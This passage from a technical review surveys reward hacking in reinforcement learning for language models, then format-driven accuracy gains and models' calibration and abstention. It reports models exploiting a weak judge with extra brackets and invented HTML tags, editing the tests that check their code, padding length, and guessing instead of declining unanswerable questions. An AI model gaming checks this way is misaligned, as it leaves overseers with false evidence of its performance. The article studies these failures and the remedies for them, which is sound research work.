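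Adding rewards before normalizing them can also let the reward that varies most determine most of the advantage, according to *Decomposer* (2026), which uses *GDPO*'s method to train a model that converts music into programs. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds that rewards can offset each other, and dividing by the total's smaller standard deviation then magnifies noise. If every long response is right and every short one is wrong, rewards of 1 for correctness and 1 for brevity give every response a total of 1. A third reward that varies by only 0.01 would then determine all the advantages.

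Separate normalization prevents differences in scale from having this effect, but it can exaggerate minor faults. If seven of eight responses have the right format, the eighth gets a format advantage of −2.65, the same size as the +2.65 that the only right answer in a group of eight gets for correctness.

### When the easier reward wins

Separate normalization also doesn't stop a model from pursuing an easy reward at the expense of correctness. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues explain why with a model that can pursue either an easy bonus or a correct answer. Pursuing the bonus always earns it, and also gives a correct answer with probability η. Pursuing correctness earns both rewards with probability η, and otherwise earns the correctness reward alone with probability ρ. If each reward is worth 1, pursuing the bonus has the higher average total by

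(1 − η)(1 − ρ).

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the totals are 1.10 and 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that in this case GRPO, averaged over the randomness of sampling, shifts the model entirely to the bonus, even if the model initially favors correctness. The difference disappears as η approaches 1. This may be why a reward for using tags is often harmless, since using tags rarely interferes with a correct answer.

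Two bonuses were tested on mathematics problems. One rewarded responses under 200 tokens. The other imitated a faulty checker by rewarding negative final answers, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
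| (Before training) | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Correctness + bonus | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × bonus | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Each reward normalized separately | 15.1 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| Bonus only for right answers | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

Using a smaller weight usually failed because GRPO cancels the weight when a group has no right answers. Normalizing the rewards separately has the same weakness. In such a group, correctness contributes nothing, and the short or negative answers get the full advantage. Li and colleagues tested a version without *GDPO*'s final rescaling, but that step probably would not have prevented the collapse, because it multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same factor.

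The remedy in the last row, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), gives a reward of 1 for a right answer that also earns the bonus, 0.5 for a right answer without it, and 0 for any wrong answer. Compared with training for correctness alone, TAG shortened responses by 33% for the smaller model and 44% for the larger one, but lowered the share of problems solved by 3 to 5 percentage points. It also worked for programming, where adding a reward for speed had led models to write programs that ran fast but gave wrong results.

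TAG requires a choice of which reward comes first. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes the model least. This method selected correctness in every test, but they caution that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches the developer's goal. TAG also gives full credit to any wrong answer that the correctness checker accepts.

Both bonuses were easy to earn and conflicted with correctness on most problems. These experiments therefore show that summing reward terms can fail badly, but they don't show how often it fails with ordinary terms.

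### Simple and complex rewards compared

Pradipta's bachelor's thesis, *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, compared three rewards for training Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, with five runs each. All three gave zero reward to any response in the wrong format.

| Reward | Weights | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Accuracy 0.8, format 0.2 | 48.4% | 287 |
| With length and repetition terms | Accuracy 0.8, format 0.05, length 0.1, avoiding repetition 0.05 | 22.8% | 412 |
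| With a term for reasoning words as well | Accuracy 0.7, format 0.05, length 0.1, avoiding repetition 0.05, reasoning words 0.1 | 29.9% | 385 |

Three of the five runs with the second reward collapsed. Its length term scored longer responses higher, up to a cap, whether or not the answer was correct, and the models learned to write long text with little content. The third reward included a term for words such as "First" and "Step 1", which then appeared in nearly every response. Models trained with the simple reward used such words in 64.9% of responses without being rewarded for them.

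The repeated runs make this stronger evidence than most comparisons of rewards, but the weight on format changed along with the added terms. Pradipta also reports accuracies that are hard to reconcile. Responses with reasoning words were about 48% to 52% correct under all three rewards, yet almost every response under the third reward contained such words, and overall accuracy under that reward was only 29.9%. The experiment suggests that these added terms did harm, but not that simple rewards are always better.

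### Limiting how training changes the model

Some remedies leave the reward unchanged. A drift penalty, usually called a KL penalty, is the penalty for diverging from the starting model that many versions of GRPO include. Gradient regularization instead discourages the model from settling where a small change in its weights would sharply change the reward. If J is the average reward and ∇J is its gradient, which measures how J responds to changes in the weights, training maximizes

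J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the restraint. The idea is that an exploit often depends on a narrow pattern, such as unusual punctuation that confuses a judge, so its reward forms a sharp peak.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on GSM8K in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with rewards for format and correctness. The correctness reward came from either a rule-based checker or a weak judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the right answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy in percent.

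| Training | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, rules | 0.5B, weak judge | 1.5B, weak judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No restraint | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Drift penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When training was unconstrained, models learned to get undeserved reward from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularization gave the best result in every column of the results table, but even with it, the smaller model scored 15 points lower with the weak judge than with the rule-based checker. With the rule-based checker, gradient regularization kept the smaller model from optimizing mainly for the format reward, so its accuracy rose while its formatting got slightly worse.

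Gradient regularization adds little to training time. In another mathematics experiment, it increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. Its theoretical justification is weaker, because it assumes that outputs vary continuously, and text does not. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favor an exploit that works over a broad range of outputs.

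A drift penalty can fail completely if the starting model already uses an exploit some of the time. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to return both a solution and the file that tested it, so it could pass by changing the tests. The starting model had learned from example solutions, 10% of which cheated this way. After reinforcement learning, the model changed the tests in more than 96% of cases, whether it was trained with either of two drift penalties or with none.

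The penalty's small size helps explain the result. If a model cheats in a tenth of its responses, learning to cheat every time produces a divergence of about ln 10, or 2.3. At the strongest setting, 0.01, the penalty is only 0.023, compared with a reward of 1 for passing the tests. Damani and colleagues also note that cheating responses can share most of their tokens with honest ones.

The paper's own remedy, VARL, trains a second model to distinguish the example solutions from the first model's outputs. It multiplies the reward for passing the tests by the second model's estimate of the probability that the response is one of the examples. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Adding the two rewards worked less well on this task than multiplying them, because a cheating response could still earn the reward for passing even when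 the second model detected it.

VARL needs most of its examples to be honest, and the second model can rely on surface features. When Damani and colleagues used VARL for story writing and let the second model read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and story lengths swung widely during training. Giving the second model summaries instead made training more stable.

### Which exploits remained

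These trials tested different failures, so success against one is weak evidence of success against the others. For example, the experiments did not test TAG with a faulty correctness checker, or gradient regularization on a model that can edit its own tests.

| Remedy | Failure tested | What happened to the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Composite medical reward | Missing or misplaced reasoning | Detected violations fell clearly for one of two models; the checks could miss new wordings |
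| Three-level abstention reward | Guessing | Errors fell sharply, but a rule-based checker led to near-total abstention |
| Separate normalization | An easy bonus competing with correctness | The model still pursued the bonus |
| TAG | An easy bonus competing with correctness | Mostly prevented, with no new exploit reported |
| Drift penalty | A weak judge and editable tests | Reduced with the judge, but not with editable tests |
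| Gradient regularization | A weak judge and too much focus on format | Reduced, with no new exploit reported |
| VARL | Editable tests | Nearly eliminated; in story writing, the second model relied on length |

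## What released models show about format gains and confidence

When developers publish versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, outsiders can run both on the same questions and score the answers. Such comparisons show that a large gain in measured accuracy can come mostly from a change in output format. The evidence on confidence seems to conflict, because reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before answering, state their confidence more accurately than ordinary chat models but are less likely to decline a question that has no answer.

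### Scoring the same outputs twice

After training on mathematics, models often score higher on multiple-choice tests in other subjects, which suggests that the skills carry over. To check this, Lyu ran several base models (models before reinforcement learning) and their trained versions, then scored the outputs with answer extractors copied from public code. Lyu then rescored the same outputs with a new "fixed extractor", which accepts an option letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", on its own line, or after the word "option" or "choice".

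Two quantities describe the difference:

format gain = gain under the public extractor − gain under the fixed extractor

format share = format gain / gain under the public extractor

In the earlier ARC-Challenge example with Qwen2.5-7B, the two gains were 30.6 and 9.8 points, so the format gain was 20.8 points and the format share was 68%.

The remaining 9.8-point gain is probably still an overestimate. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 outputs, compared with seven of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the base model had given the right answer in a form the extractor didn't recognize, usually by writing out the whole option on its own line. Counting these answers raises the base model's accuracy from 78.4% to 87.0%, close to the trained model's 88.2%.

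The choice of extractor can even change the sign of the result. The table shows the gain that each extractor gives on these outputs.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | The last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or an answer stated in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
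| simple-evals | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The simple-evals extractor comes with a prompt that asks for an "Answer:" line, but Lyu's prompts did not ask for one. Across all the models, tests and prompts in the study, the highest and lowest gains measured on the same outputs differed by a median of 15 points.

### How much of the gain was format

Four pairs of models had clear gains that the fixed extractor could check. All four trained models came from the SimpleRL project, and their base models had seven billion parameters. The average gain on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge was 22.5 points under the public extractors and 4.0 under the fixed one. The format share was 82% (95% interval, 77% to 87%) when pooled over 46 comparisons, each combining one pair, test, prompt and public extractor.

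Lyu pooled only comparisons with a clearly positive gain and enough readable answers from both models. Without the clear-gain requirement, the share falls to 75%, so that requirement strengthens the effect somewhat but does not create it.

The base and trained versions of a model wrote their answers in different places. Among the answers that the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% of the base models' outputs contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. But on free-response mathematics questions, both versions used a box in 96% to 97% of readable answers, and extractors that check only the box showed almost no format gain.

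Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules might have produced the result. To check this, two language models read 2,720 of the responses with the name of the model that wrote each one hidden, and a third settled their disagreements, but no person has read the responses. The models' readings gave a format share of 77%, and the difference from the extractor's 82% is within the margin of error.

The format share also depends on the prompt. It was 86% when the prompt did not specify a format and 79% when it specified a boxed answer. A third prompt, which Lyu used in a pilot, gave only 31% for one pair of models on MMLU. Under that prompt, the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, and the trained model in 24%. When they gave a readable answer, their accuracy was almost equal, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Training had mainly taught the model to state an answer. This counts as a real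 improvement when the format share is calculated, so a low share does not prove that a model learned more about the subject.

### A larger model and a failed extractor

The result did not hold for the one larger pair with enough data. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the format share was 2%, with an interval from −19% to 20%. The base model already boxed 99% of its answers when asked to, and the trained model boxed only 15% when not asked. The models therefore differed too little in format for answer extraction to produce much of a gain.

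Before generating these outputs, Lyu committed to treating a share below 40% as evidence that the main result applies only to models with seven billion parameters or fewer. That reading is cautious, but this pair of models also differs from the others in training method and developer, so a low share may not be due to size.

A pilot with Llama-3.1-8B shows how a second extractor can mislead. After training, the model more often put answers where the fixed extractor does not check, so measured accuracy fell by 19 points on 100 questions. Among the answers that extractor could read, accuracy was 73.8% before training and 75.5% after. An extractor that checks only the box found no answers from either version, so it showed no change.

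### Base models that score too low

Lyu's 82% does not estimate how much of the published gains came from format, because the developers used different prompts and settings. SimpleRL's developers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU. On Lyu's outputs, the base and trained models score 24.0% and 55.8% if only boxed answers count, and 53.6% and 57.4% under the fixed extractor. The trained model's score is nearly the same in all three cases, so almost all the difference between the reported gains comes from the base model's score.

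In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers about reinforcement learning. Most of the papers reported an accuracy for the base model that was well below the official figure or the result of a standardized evaluation. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the base model did in those other evaluations. Chandak and colleagues suggest that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could produce much of the improvement without training.

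*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 70.8%. A standardized evaluation gave the untrained model about 64%, which would reduce the gain to about 7 points instead of 21. But the two scores come from different evaluations, and better settings might have raised the trained model's score too, so the comparison casts doubt on the size of the gain without measuring it. Measuring it would require evaluating both versions under the same settings, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish trained models and individual outputs.

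In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared a base model and a trained model, each with and without a few solved examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 39.6 | 36.0 |
| Base, with examples | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Trained, no examples | 76.0 | 61.4 |
| Trained, with examples | 73.2 | 45.0 |

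On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, including the examples in the prompt improved the base model's score nearly as much as training did. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples produced only about a third of the improvement from training. A weak baseline therefore explains nearly all of the gain on GSM8K but much less of it on MATH-500. The examples also lowered the trained model's scores, so a fair comparison should use the prompt that suits each model.

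### What carries over to other problems

In their main experiments, Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct themselves, so the reward is known. They rewarded an answer only if it was correct and inside answer tags or a box. They then measured strict accuracy, which counts only answers that meet the same requirement, and lenient accuracy, which counts correct answers in any form.

Training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy by 23 points on GSM8K and 13 points on MATH-500, but it raised lenient accuracy by only 5 and 3 points. Format therefore accounts for a little over three quarters of the gain in strict accuracy on both tests. The model learned the format on GSM8K and also used it on MATH-500.

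One habit did not carry over to new problems. In one heavily trained run, the model's responses to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, leaving only an answer in tags, but its solutions to new problems stayed at their normal length.

Du and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates it into features people can often interpret. The features that training strengthened most were active on arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. Adding these features to the untrained model's activity raised its strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% it reached through training. The share of responses with a properly marked answer rose from 9% to 60%. This is better evidence than a correlation that the features affect format, because the researchers changed them directly.

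Longer training did improve the answers. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps without decaying the learning rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, up from 30.0% for the untrained model. By then, 98% of responses had a properly marked answer, and strict accuracy was also 40.8%. About 86% of the feature strengthening had occurred in the first 50 steps of the original run. In a short run, the model may therefore learn the format but little else.

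### Why the answers moved

Re-scoring can show that a model's answers moved into boxes, but not why. A reward given only for boxed answers would have this effect, as in the experiments of Du and colleagues. Training prompts that ask for a box could have it too, even with a more flexible checker. A third possibility is that training on free-response mathematics questions extended boxing to other subjects. The base models in Lyu's study already boxed nearly all their readable answers to such questions.

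The stored outputs are consistent with all three explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to retrain the same base model while changing only the reward or only the prompt. Lyu compared two SimpleRL versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with different recipes. Their format shares were 81% and 79% on matching comparisons, so the change in recipe had little effect on the result.

### Confidence in GPT-4

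The best-known calibration figures for a released model come from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On part of MMLU, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before the final stages of training to 0.074 after them. OpenAI calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters.

GPT-4's final training relied largely on human preferences, so this result has limited bearing on training with checkable answers. It also does not show how well the model could state its confidence in words.

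### Reasoning models decline fewer questions

Suppose a user says that a vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't state its weight. A reliable model should ask for the weight or explain that it can't calculate the dose. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 questions like this. Some lacked necessary facts, and others rested on false premises or had no known answer. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels for 88% of a sample.

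Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, than the chat models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the other was s1.1, a version of Qwen2.5-32B. The decline also appeared in mathematics and science, where these models are strongest. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length raised its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

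Both reasoning models learned by supervised training on another model's written reasoning, so this comparison isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Tulu 3 provides more relevant evidence because its developers published a checkpoint after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved during supervised training and preference training, then fell after the stage with verifiable rewards, as we would expect if those rewards encourage guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise suspect that a reward for clear-cut answers affects how models handle uncertain questions.

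The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning even when their final answers expressed none. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models have some internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but do not abstain when it isn't. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both chat and reasoning models, so part of the problem is their default behavior.

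### Reasoning models state confidence better

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compared six reasoning models with related chat models on six sets of answerable questions, asking each model for an answer and a confidence level. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration.

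Higher accuracy does not explain all of this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its chat counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reasoning itself, in which a model considers alternatives and revises its view. Calibration improved steadily over the course of a reasoning model's response, and it got worse when they removed the exploring and backtracking. Chat models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way. The researchers also cite a comparison of Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off, but every published figure for the reasoning mode is identical to the figure for another model, QwQ. This suggests a copying error, so the other experiments are better evidence.

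*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. It compares chat models with distilled models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and with models that other developers made by applying reinforcement learning to the same distilled models. Each pair of numbers in the table gives accuracy and ECE, both in percent. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. The last column counts the questions each model declined on SimpleQA and FreshQA, a second factual test.

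| Size | Model | AIME | GPQA-Diamond (science) | SimpleQA | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Chat | 11.3 / 76.0 | 35.8 / 46.9 | 6.0 / 62.5 | 1,136 |
| | Distilled | 46.7 / 34.2 | 54.0 / 24.4 | 5.7 / 71.9 | 102 |
| | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 57.7 / 22.2 | 56.1 / 22.5 | 5.3 / 70.5 | 103 |
| 32B | Chat | 9.7 / 75.2 | 39.4 / 41.1 | 5.3 / 62.3 | 2,492 |
| | Distilled | 65.7 / 24.0 | 62.6 / 21.7 | 7.3 / 70.2 | 76 |
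| | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 51.3 / 18.3 | 63.6 / 17.4 | 6.8 / 62.4 | 63 |

ECE was lower after reinforcement learning in every comparison with the distilled models, including those on tests not shown here. For the 14B model on reasoning tests, the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is an upper limit on average confidence, changed by at most about one point, so higher accuracy could account for nearly all of the drop in ECE. On AIME, however, the 32B model's accuracy and ECE both fell, so it seems to have become less confident, though this result covers only 60 distinct problems.

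The models may also have gotten better at recognizing their own errors, since AUROC rose after reinforcement learning in six of the eight comparisons on reasoning tests.

### How both findings can be true

Calibration and abstention are different abilities. A model could calculate a dose for a dog whose weight is not given by assuming a weight, state 5% confidence, and be well calibrated. It would still fail a test of abstention because it answered. Yoon and colleagues required an answer to every question, and Zeng and colleagues left declined questions out of their calibration scores. Kirichenko and colleagues did not ask models how confident they were.

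Zeng and colleagues found that the reasoning models were better calibrated than the chat models on science and mathematics but declined far fewer factual questions. Nearly all of the drop in declined questions came with distillation, and reinforcement learning barely changed the rate. The 14B and 32B distilled models started from base models rather than the chat versions in the comparison, so they may never have had the training that taught the chat models to decline.

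On questions that the 14B chat model declined, the corresponding model with reinforcement learning was right only 2.75% of the time, so declining would usually have been the better choice. Its ECE of 0.69 on those questions implies an average confidence of roughly 70%. The smaller reasoning models were badly overconfident on obscure facts. Reasoning helps a model check a calculation, but it may not help much when the model never learned the fact.

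DeepSeek's larger models show a milder version of the problem. The chat model DeepSeek-V3 declined 480 questions and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 declined 81. But R1 was more accurate on SimpleQA (29.7% right compared with 21.4%) and better calibrated (an ECE of 0.324 compared with 0.515). Zeng and colleagues also cite a test in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o and declined more questions, so a reasoning model evidently doesn't have to lose the ability to decline.

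### Newer models and missing training records

These comparisons of confidence use models from 2025 or earlier, so their results for DeepSeek-R1 or o1 may not apply to the leading models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Dai and Wang's measurements of GPT-5.2 on MMLU are more recent, but strong models answer most MMLU questions correctly, which keeps ECE low even when a model is overconfident.

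*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith et al., 2026) cites an independent test of Jev, a commercial model whose developer says it was trained to make calibrated decisions. In the test, swapping the descriptions attached to "yes" and "no" changed about half of Jev's answers.

Even for older models, researchers usually have to infer what caused a change in confidence. Developers rarely publish the rewards they used or the checkpoints between stages, and a chat model and a reasoning model may differ in their data, prompts and supervised training as well as in reinforcement learning. When Lyu searched for models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a public base model, 12 candidates did not qualify, almost all because their developers had first distilled or fine-tuned the starting model. Tulu 3 is a useful exception because its checkpoints separate the stages, but they show the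 effect of only one developer's recipe.
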